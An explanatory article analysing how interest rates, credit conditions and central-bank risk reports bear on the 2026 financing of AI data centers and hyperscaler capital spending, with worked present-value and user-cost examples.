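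Suppliers face the risk that customers won't meet their spending commitments. In its November 2026 securities filing, the AI developer Anthropic disclosed roughly $895 billion of future commitments, more than Oracle's backlog of promised revenue. Suppliers can borrow and build on the strength of such commitments, but customers can meet them only if they keep earning or raising enough money. Some large companies also own shares in the smaller firms that buy from them, so if one of those firms failed, they would lose both a customer and an investment.

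The Fed counted these obligations for the first time in its November *Financial Stability Report*. For Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle, it found over $1 trillion of leases that had not started and over $2 trillion of take-or-pay contracts and guarantees, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The same companies have around $800 billion of ordinary debt. EconoTimes reports that their debt had passed that level by midyear, while Fed governor Michael Barr said in mid-November that it would pass it before the end of the year.

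*Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Bank of England's total, which includes existing debt, is just over $4 trillion for a slightly different group that includes SpaceX. Adding debt to the Fed's figure gives about $3.8 trillion, so the two central banks roughly agree. Neither total is an estimate of losses. The Fed adds up payments due over many years without discounting them, and a guarantee costs nothing if the chips hold their value.

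High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private lenders hold the riskier parts of the debt. The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure, under a broad Fed definition that includes big technology companies, private credit funds and electric utilities as well as data center developers. Barr was concerned that investors can't easily tell who would bear the losses. He argued that this opacity "can exacerbate selloffs when investor sentiment shifts", because lenders who can't see who holds the risk may pull back from all borrowers.

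### Dearer credit and refused credit

So far, most AI borrowers have had to pay more for credit but have still been able to get it. More expensive credit adds a few billion dollars a year to the hyperscalers' interest, whereas a borrower that can't get a loan at any rate its project could bear may be left with a half-finished data center that has already used up most of the money and earns nothing. CoreWeave's own bonds, at 18%, are near the point where credit is so expensive that it might as well be unavailable.

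In January 2026 Fed staff called the risks from business debt "moderate" and thought most technology companies owed so little that they could easily borrow more, according to Ma (2026), in *Fed staff are more worried about stock prices than tech debt*. Moody's analysts wrote of the hyperscalers in July that "credit metrics are still very strong for most of these companies," Axios reports, though they also saw a material change in the structure of the companies' balance sheets.

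By November the Fed was paying more attention, but its report gave no sign that lending had stopped. Spreads on corporate bonds were still below their long-run median. They had hardly changed for investment-grade companies and had widened slightly for riskier ones, according to Yicai. AI-related borrowers had raised more than $680 billion by October, about five times the total for all of 2023, so lenders were not turning them away. The Fed also judged the banking system sound and resilient.

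People in the markets were more worried than those prices suggest. Of 23 market contacts the New York Fed surveyed in September and October, 87% named AI as a major risk to financial stability, up from 50% in the spring. The sample is tiny, and some respondents were thinking of share prices or AI-driven cyberattacks rather than debt. In a larger Bank of America survey that Patterson cited in August, almost 40% of fund managers thought hyperscaler spending was the most likely cause of a panic in the debt market, though they kept buying the bonds.

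In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England is most concerned about how a refusal to lend might spread. It says AI financing has become "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", making stress in one area more likely to reach another. It found that spillovers between markets had been limited so far, even though government bond yields in several countries had come close to two-decade highs. It expects AI companies to need still more money in 2027, from a wider range of lenders.

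Lenders usually become choosier before they refuse to lend, and they had started becoming choosier by November. Brill writes that credit investors now want faster repayment, stronger leases and more collateral, on top of their preference for finished buildings. Alphabet can meet such terms or do without the loan, but a developer that needs money to finish a building may be unable to meet them at any interest rate.

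The funds that lend to weaker companies are also under pressure. Business development companies, which raise money from investors and lend it to smaller firms, hold some of the riskier data center debt. According to Yicai's account of the Fed report, their prices had fallen, investors were withdrawing more than they put in, and funds were still limiting withdrawals. Such funds have less to lend, even at attractive rates. Lenders to Oracle's data center project in New Mexico already had paper losses. By November, the project's $18 billion loan was trading at about 90 cents on the dollar, according to Dubitsky, so a new lender could buy into that loan at a discount instead of financing the next project.

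TrendForce argues that the AI buildout is still safer than the telecom boom of the late 1990s, when some companies' capex reached 150–200% of operating cash flow before lenders pulled back. By the autumn, though, Amazon and Alphabet had passed 120%, and projections for Oracle were near 200%. Amazon and Alphabet have large, profitable businesses to fall back on, unlike most of the telecom companies. Of the three, Oracle's plans depend most on continued lending.

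## What a higher rate does to the value of data centers and tech shares

Interest rates matter even to a company with no debt. Before it builds a data center, it has to judge whether the money the site will earn over many years is worth more than the money it costs today, and that depends partly on interest rates. Investors make the same judgment when they decide what to pay for a technology company's shares.

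### Present value and the cost of capital

The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into it if someone invested the money today:

**present value = payment ÷ (1 + rate)^years**

At 8% a year, $68.06 grows to $100 in five years, so $100 due in five years is worth $68.06 now. At 9% it is worth $64.99, or 4.5% less. If the $100 is due in 25 years, the same rate increase cuts its present value from $14.60 to $11.60, or about a fifth.

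A company adds up the present values of a project's expected earnings and compares the total with the project's cost. It discounts those earnings at its cost of capital, the return that shareholders and lenders together require for that kind of risk. Suppose shareholders supply 80% of a company's money and want 8.75%, and lenders supply 20% and want 5%. Ignoring taxes, the cost of capital is 0.8 × 8.75% + 0.2 × 5% = 8%. If Treasury yields rise by one percentage point and both groups ask for one point more, the cost of capital rises to 9%. If only lenders ask for one point more, because credit spreads have widened, it rises to 8.2%.

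A company that funds an entire project with 5% bonds should not use 5% as its hurdle rate. Lenders accept 5% because shareholders take the first losses, and shareholders want a higher return for that risk.

Higher yields also make it harder to approve a data center that a company pays for with cash. A company that put $10 billion into ten-year Treasuries in late February 2026 would have earned $403 million a year, while the same purchase in early December would have earned $502 million. A data center has to beat that income by enough to justify its extra risk.

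Many companies don't seem to reason this way. *The impact of interest* (Best, Born and Menkhoff, 2025), a survey of German firms, found that a one-percentage-point fall in loan rates raises investment by about 7%, but that many firms don't adjust at all. Often those firms have ample cash, or their projects are too clearly good or bad for a change in loan rates to matter. This helps explain how the hyperscalers could ignore the Fed while they paid for the buildout from cash flow.

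### The yearly cost of owning an asset

Economists measure the effect of rates on investment with the user cost of capital, which goes back to work by Dale Jorgenson in 1963. It is the yearly cost of having an asset in use:

**yearly cost per dollar of asset = required return + depreciation − expected price gain**

Wilson's *User Cost* explains the cost of using equipment with the example of a leased car. The rent has to cover wear and tear, the fall in the car's market value, any taxes, and the interest the owner could have earned by selling the car and investing the money. A company that owns its equipment can be treated as renting it to itself at a rent that covers the same costs.

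Suppose the required return on an AI chip is 8% and the chip loses 20% of its value a year through wear and age. A dollar of chips then costs 28 cents a year. If new chips of the same computing power also get 10% cheaper every year, old ones lose value faster and the cost rises to 38 cents. If chip prices instead rise by 5% a year, the cost is only 23 cents. Rising prices are plausible, since Microsoft (2026) said in July that higher component prices had added to its capital spending.

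A one-point rise in the required return adds one cent in all three cases, which is a smaller share of 38 cents than of 23. The more an asset costs for reasons other than interest, the smaller the percentage increase in its cost when rates rise. Howes and von Ende-Becker, in *Monetary Policy and Intangible Investment*, compare assets that lose 3%, 10% and 25% of their value a year, all financed at 5%. One extra point of interest raises their yearly cost by 12.5%, 6.7% and 3.3%, respectively. (The article prints the last figure as 0.3%, but 1 divided by 30 is 3.3%.) They put depreciation in the United States at about 3% a year for business buildings and 13% for equipment.

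### Chips and buildings at 8% and 9%

The formula gives the cost for a single year, while the whole dollar is still invested. Over an asset's life, the owner gradually gets the money back and needs a return on less of it. The level annual payment that repays one dollar over *n* years, with a return of *r*, is:

**payment = r ÷ (1 − (1 + r)^−n)**

The table assumes that chips last five years, that buildings and power equipment last 25, and that nothing has any resale value at the end. The percentages come from unrounded payments.

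| Asset | Payment at 8% (cents per dollar) | Payment at 9% (cents per dollar) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, 5 years | 25.0 | 25.7 | 2.6% |
| Buildings and power, 25 years | 9.4 | 10.2 | 8.7% |
| 60% chips, 40% buildings and power | 18.8 | 19.5 | 3.9% |

At a required return of 8%, the owner needs 8 cents of return in the first year on each dollar invested in chips or a building. That is less than a third of the 25.0-cent payment on chips, and the other 17 cents pay back the purchase price. It is most of the 9.4-cent payment on a building, so a higher required return raises the building payment by a larger percentage.

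Farran warned that a Fed more inclined to raise rates would raise the bar for AI investments, and the 3.9% gives a sense of how much. A $10 billion data center would have to earn $1.95 billion a year after running costs, up from $1.88 billion. Its prices would not have to rise by the full 3.9%, because they also cover electricity and staff.

A higher rate changes the value of a finished data center more than the threshold for building a new one. If a $10 billion site earns exactly what an 8% return requires, and investors start to demand 9%, its expected earnings are worth about $9.5 billion, a loss of $474 million. Buildings and power equipment account for $319 million of that loss, although they cost less than the chips. An owner with a long lease and fixed-rate debt could ignore the loss unless it wanted to sell the site or borrow against it. The owner might recover some of the loss if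 higher rates stopped competitors from building and the price of computing rose.

Company disclosures suggest these assumptions are reasonable. Alphabet said servers would take about 60% of its 2026 capex. Reuters reports that AI chips may need replacing every few years, while buildings, land and power connections can last 20 to 30 years. Microsoft is more cautious about the buildings. Directions on Microsoft (2025) quotes its finance chief, Amy Hood, as saying long-lived assets would support the business for "the next 15 years and beyond". If the buildings lasted 15 years instead of 25, the increase for the 60/40 mix would be 3.5%.

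Microsoft's spending has also shifted toward short-lived assets. They made up about half of its capex in the quarter to September 2025, two thirds of $41 billion in the quarter to June 2026, and about three quarters of $45.2 billion in the next quarter, according to Yicai. With the asset lives in the table, the effect of a one-point rise in interest rates falls from 4.3% to 3.3% as the chip share goes from half to three quarters. Some of that shift came from higher memory and storage prices, so the company didn't necessarily buy many more chips for each building.

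A data center also involves two decisions, first to start the site and later to fill the building with chips. Once the building is up, its cost is sunk, and the company only has to decide whether to buy the chips, which a one-point rise in rates makes just 2.6% more expensive. Higher rates affect the decision to start a new site more than the table shows, because the money earns nothing during construction. Each year of construction adds nearly 1% to the effect of a one-point rise.

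### Chip life and revenue matter more

The next table takes the same $10 billion data center, with 60% of the money in chips, and changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives the return the project would earn if it charged its planned prices and replaced its chips at the original cost.

| Change | Yearly shortfall | Return earned |
|---|---|---|
| Required return rises from 8% to 9% | $72 million | 8.0% |
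| Revenue is 10% below plan | $188 million or more | 5.3% or less |
| Chips last four years instead of five | $309 million | 3.5% |

Losing one year of chip life lowers the site's value about as much as a rise in the required return from 8% to just above 12%. The revenue line leaves out running costs. If the site has to pay for power and staff regardless of demand, a 10% loss of revenue removes a larger share of what remains after those costs. With running costs at a quarter of planned revenue, the shortfall would be $250 million.

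A 10% miss is plausible, since OpenAI reportedly missed its fourth-quarter revenue goal by almost 20%. Customers' contracts also usually end well before the assets wear out. Microsoft had $678 billion of contracted future revenue in July, and those contracts ran for an average of 2.3 years. The company will have to sell the use of its chips for their remaining years, and of its buildings for most of their lives, at prices nobody knows yet.

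Delays in switching on new chips are expensive for the same reason. A chip with a five-year life that sits idle for its first three months loses a twentieth of its earning time if it still becomes obsolete on the same date. That costs roughly twice as much as a one-point rise in the required return. Microsoft told investors that it had cut the time between delivery and use of new AI chips in its largest regions by nearly half over the past fiscal year. That reduction may have been worth more to the company than any plausible change in Fed policy.

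Assuming equal payments each year probably overstates the effect of rates on chips slightly, because older chips tend to earn less once faster ones arrive. If a chip's earnings fell by 20% a year, it would have to earn 36 cents per dollar of its cost in the first year at an 8% rate, and a one-point rise would increase that amount by about 2.3%. The effect is smaller because more of the money would come back early, before the higher rate had time to compound.

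Companies also choose how many years to depreciate an asset over, which can differ from how long it lasts. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* (2026) reports that Microsoft lengthened the assumed life of its data centers in July. If the assumed life of a $10 billion building goes from 15 years to 20, depreciation falls from $667 million a year to $500 million. Profit rises, but the building costs the same cash and earns the same rent, so its present value before tax doesn't change. Assumptions like this will affect reported profits more as depreciation grows. Rijo shows that Alphabet's quarterly depreciation had already risen by 49% in a year.

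### Evidence from earlier rate rises

The way investment responded to past rate changes fits the arithmetic better for chips than for buildings. *The Rise of Intangible Investment and the Transmission of Monetary Policy*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago in 2023, estimates how different kinds of investment respond to rates. The Fed often raises rates because the economy is strong, so rates and investment can rise together. The estimates therefore use only rate changes between 1969 and 2007 that the Fed's own economic forecasts did not explain.

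Nine quarters after a one-point rise in the inflation-adjusted one-year Treasury rate, spending on housing and consumer durables was about 3.1% lower than it would otherwise have been. Spending on ordinary business equipment was 2.1% lower. Spending on high-tech equipment and intellectual property, such as software, hardly responded.

But spending on business buildings was 2.1% higher, the opposite of what user cost predicts. One suggested reason is that large projects take so long to plan that they respond late. Another is that builders who lose work on houses take on offices and warehouses instead. The arithmetic predicts that buildings are the part of a data center most sensitive to rates, but the historical record does not support that prediction. The data also end in 2007, when cloud computing had barely begun.

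Researchers disagree about why short-lived assets respond so little. Howes and von Ende-Becker argue that these assets depreciate quickly and that companies tend to buy software and fund research with their own cash. They rely on a 2021 working paper which found that physical investment fell by up to 3% after a rate rise and intangible investment by 1%. The published version, *Monetary policy and intangible investment* (Döttling and Ratnovski, 2023), calls the evidence on depreciation mixed and suggests that depreciation plays a smaller role. The differences it reports are greatest among companies that have trouble raising money, which points to access to credit as the main cause.

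The answer matters for AI because chips are short-lived, like software, but some companies buy them with debt. VoxEU's *Technological progress reduces the effectiveness of monetary policy* puts depreciation at 10–40% a year for intangible assets and under 10% for physical ones. A chip that lasts five years loses value at a rate within the intangible range. But chips are physical, lenders accept them as collateral, and neoclouds buy them with borrowed money. If short lives explain the weak response to rates, spending on AI chips should also respond weakly, however a company pays for them. If cash funding explains it, the move to debt could make chip spending much more sensitive to rates than the old data suggest. Döttling and Ratnovski's results favor the cash-funding explanation, which makes the June argument more plausible for neoclouds than for Microsoft, whose operating cash flow still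 covers its capex.

### Shares as very long assets

A share has no maturity date, so most of its value usually comes from profits many years away. If a company's payouts to shareholders grow at a steady rate forever, the share is worth:

**value = next year's payout ÷ (discount rate − growth rate)**

If a hypothetical mature company will pay $5 a share next year and raise the payout by 3% a year, its share is worth $5 ÷ (0.08 − 0.03) = $100 at a discount rate of 8%. A hypothetical AI company that pays nothing for ten years while it builds, then pays $10.79 a share in year 11 and raises that by 3% a year, is also worth $100 a share today. If the discount rate rises to 9% and nothing else changes, the mature company's share falls to $83 and the AI company's to $76.

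Duration is roughly the percentage by which an asset's price falls when the discount rate rises by one percentage point. The mature share has a duration of about 17 and the AI share about 24. (Textbook formulas, which apply to very small changes in rates, give 20 and 29.) The nine-year bond that fell to $925 when yields rose from 3% to 4% has a duration of about 7.5. The AI share is more sensitive than the mature share because its profits are more distant, but even the mature share is more than twice as sensitive as the bond.

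Borrowing adds less to a share's sensitivity to interest rates than the June commentary implied. Suppose the mature company's business is worth $125 and it owes $25, so its shares are still worth $100. A one-point rise in the discount rate cuts the value of the business by a sixth, to about $104. Without debt, the shares would have fallen 17%. With fixed-rate debt, whose market value also falls, to about $23, they fall 19%. With floating-rate debt, which keeps its value, they fall 21%. The strongest hyperscalers owe much less than a fifth of what their businesses are worth, so borrowing made their shares only slightly more exposed to the discount rate.

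Share prices follow the theory only loosely. Döttling and Ratnovski found that the shares of companies with more intangible assets respond less to Fed policy. Duration alone would predict the opposite, because such companies often have their largest profits ahead of them.

### Does the ten-year yield set the discount rate?

Ehsan's advice to watch the ten-year Treasury yield, then about 4.5%, rested on the claim that it determines how investors discount distant AI profits. The yield is only part of the discount rate. The rest is the equity risk premium, the extra return investors want for holding shares instead of Treasuries:

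**discount rate for shares = Treasury yield + equity risk premium**

With a yield of 4.5% and a premium of 3.5 points, the discount rate is 8%. If the yield rises to 5.5% while enthusiasm about AI lowers the premium to 2.5 points, the discount rate is still 8% and the value of the shares doesn't change. In a panic, the premium can rise by more than yields fall, which lowers share prices. Analysts can't observe the premium directly, so they estimate it from share prices and profit forecasts, and any error in the forecasts affects the estimate.

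Profit forecasts may also change along with the yield. The table uses the same two companies.

| Change | Mature company | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| None: 8% discount rate, 3% growth | $100 | $100 |
| Discount rate rises to 9% | $83 | $76 |
| Discount rate rises to 9%, growth to 4% | $100 | $91 |
| Treasury yield rises one point, risk premium falls one point | $100 | $100 |
| Expected payouts fall by 20% | $80 | $80 |
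| AI payouts start two years late | $100 | $86 |

The third line could describe a rise in yields caused by stronger growth. In June, Jonathan Hill of Barclays told Reuters that yields after inflation had risen while inflation expectations stayed fairly contained. He considered this consistent with an AI investment boom that increases demand for capital now and could raise productivity later. If that is right, higher yields and higher future profits have the same cause, and looking only at yields overstates the harm to AI shares. But the extra profits might go to companies that use AI instead of those that build data centers. Hyperscalers' shareholders would then face a higher discount rate without higher profits to offset it.

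The effect also depends on which years the higher rates cover. If investors expect the Fed to keep its rate a quarter point higher for two years and then reverse the rise, the ten-year yield goes up by 5 basis points, because it averages those two years with eight unchanged ones. Multiplying that by the AI share's textbook duration of 29 would predict a fall of about 1.5% in the share's value. The correct figure is about 0.5%, because the discount rate is higher for only two years.

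Ehsan's figures suggest this was relevant in June. The gap between the ten-year and two-year yields had shrunk from 0.74 percentage points in February to 0.29. With the ten-year yield up by roughly 0.45 points, the two-year must have risen by about 0.9, so around two fifths of the rise in the ten-year yield came from higher rates over the next two years. He read the narrower gap as a sign that bond investors doubted growth. It also meant that the rise in yields did less damage to companies whose profits are mostly a decade away than an equal rise in rates across all future years would have done.

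He also reported that Alphabet's shares were up almost 18% for the year and Meta's were down 12%. Both companies faced the same Treasury yield, so most of the 30-point difference must have come from what investors expected each company to earn, or how risky they thought those earnings were.

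## What investors and companies did as yields rose

In October 2025 Jerome Powell, Warsh's predecessor as Fed chair, told reporters that interest rates had little effect on how many data centers companies were building. Over the next twelve months the ten-year Treasury yield rose 0.84 percentage points and the hyperscalers published new spending plans every quarter, so there is now some evidence on whether he was right.

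### Powell's case that rates hardly matter

On 29 October 2025 the Fed cut its target range by a quarter point, to 3.75–4.00%. Chris Rugaber of the Associated Press asked Powell whether the AI infrastructure boom meant that rates weren't very restrictive, and whether more cuts might lead to too much investment. Powell answered that companies build data centers because of long-run judgments about AI and productivity. He didn't know how the investments would turn out, but he didn't think they were "particularly interest sensitive compared to some of the other sectors" (Fed transcript, excerpted in EconomicGreenfield's *Jerome Powell’s October 29, 2025 Press Conference*, 2025).

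Michael McKee of Bloomberg suggested that rate cuts were more likely to stimulate AI investment than hiring. Powell replied that companies see a very high present value in data centers, and that the decision to build them is "not about 25 basis points here or there".

This argument is sound for projects that companies expect to be very profitable. Suppose a company expects a $10 billion data center to produce earnings worth $15 billion at a discount rate of 8%. At 9%, assuming the mix of chips and buildings used earlier, those earnings are worth about $14.3 billion, so the company still builds. The higher rate stops only projects that were barely worth doing at the lower one. The fall in total spending therefore depends on how many such projects there are, and Powell had no figures on their number.

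Powell's claim was also fairly narrow, since he was comparing data centers with other sectors and talking about small moves in the Fed's own rate. Fortune (2025) concluded more broadly that borrowing costs matter less because the companies have real earnings, unlike many in the dot-com boom. Powell had made the remark about earnings in answer to a different question. Connecting the two is reasonable, but this part of the case has held up worst. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds the day after he spoke, and a year later Amazon, Alphabet and Meta were all spending more than their operations brought in.

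The Fed's September 2026 increase returned its target range to 3.75–4.00%, where it stood when Powell spoke, but long-term yields were much higher than they had been then. The year 2026 is therefore a better test of whether spending responds to long-term yields than of whether it responds to a quarter-point change in the Fed's rate.

### Why companies respond slowly

Powell's view of data centers resembles what finance chiefs say about investment in general. In the third quarter of 2012, Federal Reserve Board economists Sharpe and Suarez (2014) added questions to a survey of chief financial officers and received more than 500 responses. They asked how much borrowing costs would have to rise before the company delayed or stopped investment projects, with choices ranging from half a percentage point to more than three points.

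Only 16% of companies expected to cut investment if borrowing costs rose by one percentage point, and another 15% if they rose by up to two. According to the passage quoted by the blog Social Democracy 21st Century (2014), 8% would invest more if rates fell by one point, and 68% said no fall in rates would lead them to invest more. Powell was answering questions about cuts, and by these figures companies are about half as likely to respond to a one-point cut as to a one-point increase.

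The survey gives small manufacturers the same weight as giants, and its answers are executives' predictions about their own companies, made when the Fed's rate was near zero. The published version, *Why Isn't Business Investment More Sensitive to Interest Rates?* (Sharpe and Suarez, 2021), reports that companies most often cited ample cash as the reason their investment was insensitive to rates. The hyperscalers had ample cash in 2022. Microsoft still did in 2026, with $19.6 billion of free cash flow in the quarter to June, and it expected free cash flow to stay positive for the fiscal year. Amazon's free cash flow had gone from positive to deeply negative in a year, so cash gave it a much weaker reason to ignore borrowing costs.

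In *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) studied hurdle rates, the returns companies require on new projects. They collected these rates, along with executives' estimates of their companies' cost of capital, from conference calls. In textbook finance, a company whose cost of capital rises by one point raises its hurdle rate by one point. Gormsen and Huber found a much smaller response, because companies take many years to build a change in the cost of capital into their hurdle rates.

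Suppose a company has a cost of capital of 8% and a hurdle rate of 12%. If its cost of capital rises to 9% but management leaves the hurdle rate at 12%, a project with an expected return of 12.5% still gets approved. The only change is that the gap between the hurdle rate and the cost of capital shrinks from four percentage points to three. NBER's *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, the two economists' own summary, suggests that companies may hold the hurdle rate constant so that managers have a clear and stable rule.

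These studies give three different reasons why companies might keep spending despite higher yields. All three are consistent with a company that kept building through 2026, but they imply different things about what happens next. If AI projects are very profitable, as Powell believed, the main risk to spending is disappointing revenue. If companies ignored rates because they had plenty of cash, they should become more sensitive to rates as they use it up. And if companies are slow to change their hurdle rates, the yields of 2026 might not affect construction until 2028 or later.

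### Spending plans through 2026

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) compiles the capex guidance for calendar 2026 that the four largest spenders gave in January, July and October. The April figures come from Fortune (2026) for Alphabet, *Meta just bumped its 2026 capex forecast* (Gerut, 2026) for Meta, and RTÉ for Microsoft. Amazon's April figure is inferred to be $200 billion because the company raised its plan from that amount in July. The yields are the closest available readings, so the April column uses one from mid-June, which is probably too high.

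| 2026 capex plan ($bn) | January | April | July | October | Beyond 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 200 | 200 | 220 | 220 | "meaningfully more" in 2027 |
| Alphabet | 175–185 | 180–190 | 195–205 | 195–205 | to "increase significantly" in 2027 |
| Meta | 115–135 | 125–145 | 130–145 | 135–145 | – |
| Microsoft | 140 or more (Fitzgerald's estimate) | 190 | 175 | 170 | growth in the year to June 2027 |
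| Ten-year Treasury yield | 4.03% (23 February) | about 4.55% (mid-June) | about 4.75% (late July) | 4.94% (30 October) | |

The midpoints for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta totaled $505 billion in January and $560 billion in October, an 11% increase, while the yield rose about 0.9 points. Actual spending also accelerated. In the third quarter, when the ten-year yield climbed past 5%, the four companies spent more than $210 billion, 22% more than in the second quarter and 84% more than a year earlier. Fitzgerald thinks a combined $1 trillion is likely in 2027.

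Microsoft looks like the exception because it lowered its capex figures twice, but the $15 billion cut in July only reflected an accounting change. The company now assumes that its data centers last 25 years instead of 15. A 15-year lease therefore covers only 60% of a data center's assumed life rather than all of it, so accountants treat more such leases as ordinary rent, which doesn't count as capex. Amy Hood said the company's plans hadn't otherwise changed. The $5 billion cut in October was real. According to *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card* (Chittum, 2026), Hood attributed that quarter's low spending to late deliveries of capacity from other companies and said that customers still wanted more than Microsoft could supply.

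Comparing the companies is a better test than totaling their spending plans. If bond yields were holding back spending, as the June argument implies, the companies that sell bonds should have trimmed their plans more than Microsoft, which sold none. Instead, between April and October, Amazon raised its plan by 10%, Alphabet by 8% and Meta by 4%, measured from the midpoints. Microsoft's plan fell by about 3% on the old accounting.

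The timing gives that argument slightly more support. Spending plans rose sharply between April and July, then almost stopped rising just as the ten-year yield went above 5%. But by the October reports, only about two months of the year were left to revise, and Amazon and Alphabet told investors to expect more spending in 2027.

### Why steady plans don't prove that rates are irrelevant

Demand for computing was rising along with yields. In April, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company was "compute-constrained in the near term" and that cloud revenue would have been higher with more capacity, according to CoStar. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, spoke of unprecedented demand from inside and outside the company. In July, Microsoft's Amy Hood told analysts that when engineers got more out of existing chips, the company sold the extra capacity within the same quarter.

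Shortages like these can completely hide a response to interest rates. A company might want to install $120 billion of equipment in a year when its suppliers can deliver only $100 billion. If higher rates reduce the amount it wants to $110 billion, it still installs $100 billion. The response would become visible only once supply caught up with demand. Microsoft's October revision is consistent with this, because other companies' capacity to deliver limited its spending.

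Even without shortages, a typical investment response to higher rates would be hard to detect. In the German survey by Best and colleagues, a one-point change in loan rates changed investment by about 7% on average. If a rate increase reduced investment at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta by the same proportion, a rise of 0.9 points would have cut their combined plans by around $38 billion, from almost $600 billion to $560 billion. Nobody can observe what they would have planned without the rise, and faster growth in demand could easily have hidden a cut of that size.

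Some of the increase also went to higher prices rather than more computing. Meta (2026) said in April that it was raising its spending plan mostly because of higher component prices and, to a lesser extent, because of data center costs. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of its planned $190 billion to higher prices for components such as chips. Without those price increases, the same equipment and buildings would have cost $165 billion, so the increases added about 15%.

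In the earlier example of a data center with 60% of its cost in chips, a one-point rise in the required return raises the yearly cost by 3.9%. A 15% price increase therefore has about the same effect as raising the required return from 8% to nearly 12%. Microsoft absorbed an increase of that size and went ahead, which suggests that a one-point rise in Treasury yields would not have stopped it either. The comparison is imperfect because component prices rose for every cloud company at once, and Hood said newer customer contracts could reflect the higher prices. A cloud company may find it harder to pass on a borrowing cost that a competitor with more cash doesn't have.

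Companies had also committed to much of the spending before yields rose. Of Alphabet's $1.08 trillion of future commitments, for instance, $924 billion was for purchases. A company can't cheaply cancel orders for equipment it has already agreed to buy. The contracts it signs in 2027 would be better evidence of how it views borrowing costs.

Capex guidance also excludes spending by outside investors, who cover about $33 billion of the $41 billion cost of Meta's projects in Louisiana and Texas, according to Fitzgerald's figures. If high borrowing costs led a company to use more arrangements like this, its reported capex would fall even if it kept building as much as before. Microsoft's July revision had the same effect for purely accounting reasons.

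In July, a Bernstein analyst asked Hood how Microsoft protected itself against overbuilding. She replied that chips now make up most of the spending and arrive relatively quickly after Microsoft orders them, so the company would slow those purchases first if demand weakened. It could also delay construction or leave a finished building partly empty. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, added that everyone was reading about 1873, the year a debt-financed railroad boom ended in a panic. Both were discussing the risk of losing customers, and neither mentioned the cost of borrowing.

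Hood nevertheless forecast that Microsoft's interest expense, including interest on data center leases, would exceed its interest income in the quarter to September. In 2022 analysts had expected the company to gain from higher rates. The net cost she forecast was only about $100 million, against roughly $90 billion of revenue, so it gave Microsoft no reason to change its plans.

### Delayed projects and changed financing

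A delayed data center is evidence about interest rates only if money caused the delay. Two prominent cases in the autumn fail that test.

The delay that Bloomberg reported at Oracle's New Mexico project concerned a gas pipeline meant to supply the site with energy, according to 凤凰网's *甲骨文云收入大涨62%，资本开支激增至285亿美元* (2026), a Chinese news report based on CNBC. Hilary Maxson, Oracle's finance chief, said in September that she saw no sign of the project falling behind the schedule in the company's outlook. Oracle was still applying for an air permit. The company has weak credit and lenders had doubts about the project, but those doubts didn't hold up the pipeline.

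The other case is the late delivery of capacity to Microsoft. Some of the suppliers may well struggle to borrow, but Hood gave no reason for the delays, so there is no basis for blaming interest rates.

Oracle was still increasing its spending. Its capex in the quarter to August was $28.5 billion, up from $8.5 billion a year earlier, and it left its full-year spending plan unchanged. Its cash shortfall that quarter was $5.4 billion, about a fifth of capex. That was better than projections for 2026, which had cash from operations covering only half of capex. Oracle also signed more than $30 billion of AI contracts that its chief executive, Clay Magouyrk, said required no additional capital from the company. Such contracts let a company keep growing when its own borrowing is expensive, because someone else provides the capital. Magouyrk didn't say that borrowing costs were the reason for them.

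Higher borrowing costs had a clearer effect on how companies raised money, as with CoreWeave's Meta-backed loan and Amazon's convertible bonds, than on how much they built. Neither company announced that it was building less because of borrowing costs. Executives still had to defend their ability to pay. On Amazon's October call, Andy Jassy, the chief executive, told analysts that "we can fund this plan." He said it might be more convenient to spread the spending over 25 years, but the opportunity wouldn't last.

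The projects most likely to have responded to higher yields are also the hardest to find. Hyperscalers tell shareholders when they change their budgets, but a small developer that abandons a site because it dislikes the loan terms on offer has no reason to announce it. Published plans therefore make spending look less sensitive to rates than it is, especially among neoclouds and developers. CleanSpark's concessions and Applied Digital's 9.1% suggest that some projects in that group were close to being too expensive to finance.

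### Share prices in June and July

Investors can react to a yield within seconds, so share prices should be a quicker test than construction plans. They give mixed results.

June best fits the theory that the prospect of higher rates pushes technology shares down. They fell on 5 June and again on 23 June, both times soon after news that made a rate rise look more likely. But the rate rise came in September, along with yields above 5%, and by early October the Nasdaq was at a record. If the prospect of higher rates caused the June falls, something else outweighed that effect within four months.

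In July investors seemed to care more about spending plans and sales than about interest rates. Alphabet raised its capex guidance by $15 billion and its shares dropped by about 7%, even though Google Cloud's revenue had grown by 82%. A week later Microsoft left its plans essentially unchanged and its shares rose 15.5% in a day. According to CFO Dive, that was the largest one-day gain in market value in history. The gain came the day after three members of the Fed's committee voted for an immediate rate rise.

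Dan Romanoff, an analyst at Morningstar, said that companies that spend too much on capex make investors doubt the returns, while those that spend too little seem to be falling behind. He thought Microsoft had struck the right balance. The ten-year yield was about 4.75% throughout, so it can't explain why one share fell and the other soared. Microsoft had just reported that sales at Azure, its cloud business, were up 43% and growing faster than before, which is enough to explain much of its gain. A supporter of the June argument could argue that investors also preferred Microsoft because it doesn't need the bond market, and that may also have played a part.

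### A record with yields near their peak

On 6 October the Nasdaq closed at a record while the ten-year yield was still near the 5.29% it had reached on 30 September, about 0.7 percentage points above its mid-June level. If investors had permanently added 0.7 points to the discount rate and changed nothing else, shares in the hypothetical mature company from earlier would have fallen from $100 to $88, and shares in the AI company with no payouts for ten years would have fallen from $100 to $82.

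The Nasdaq rose instead. Investors must have raised their profit forecasts, accepted a smaller premium for owning shares, or expected the higher yields not to last. The strong growth figures that helped push up yields probably also helped raise profit forecasts. The Nasdaq might have been even higher with lower yields, but the ten-year yield was clearly not the main thing moving it over those months.

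Falling yields ought to have helped technology shares, but they did not prevent sharp falls later in October either. The yield fell by 35 basis points over the month, yet on 22 October the Nasdaq Composite had its steepest one-day fall since June, according to EconoTimes' *Big Tech Earnings Put AI Returns in Focus Ahead of Fed Decision* (2026). A week later, Alphabet lost almost 13% and about $500 billion of market value in a day.

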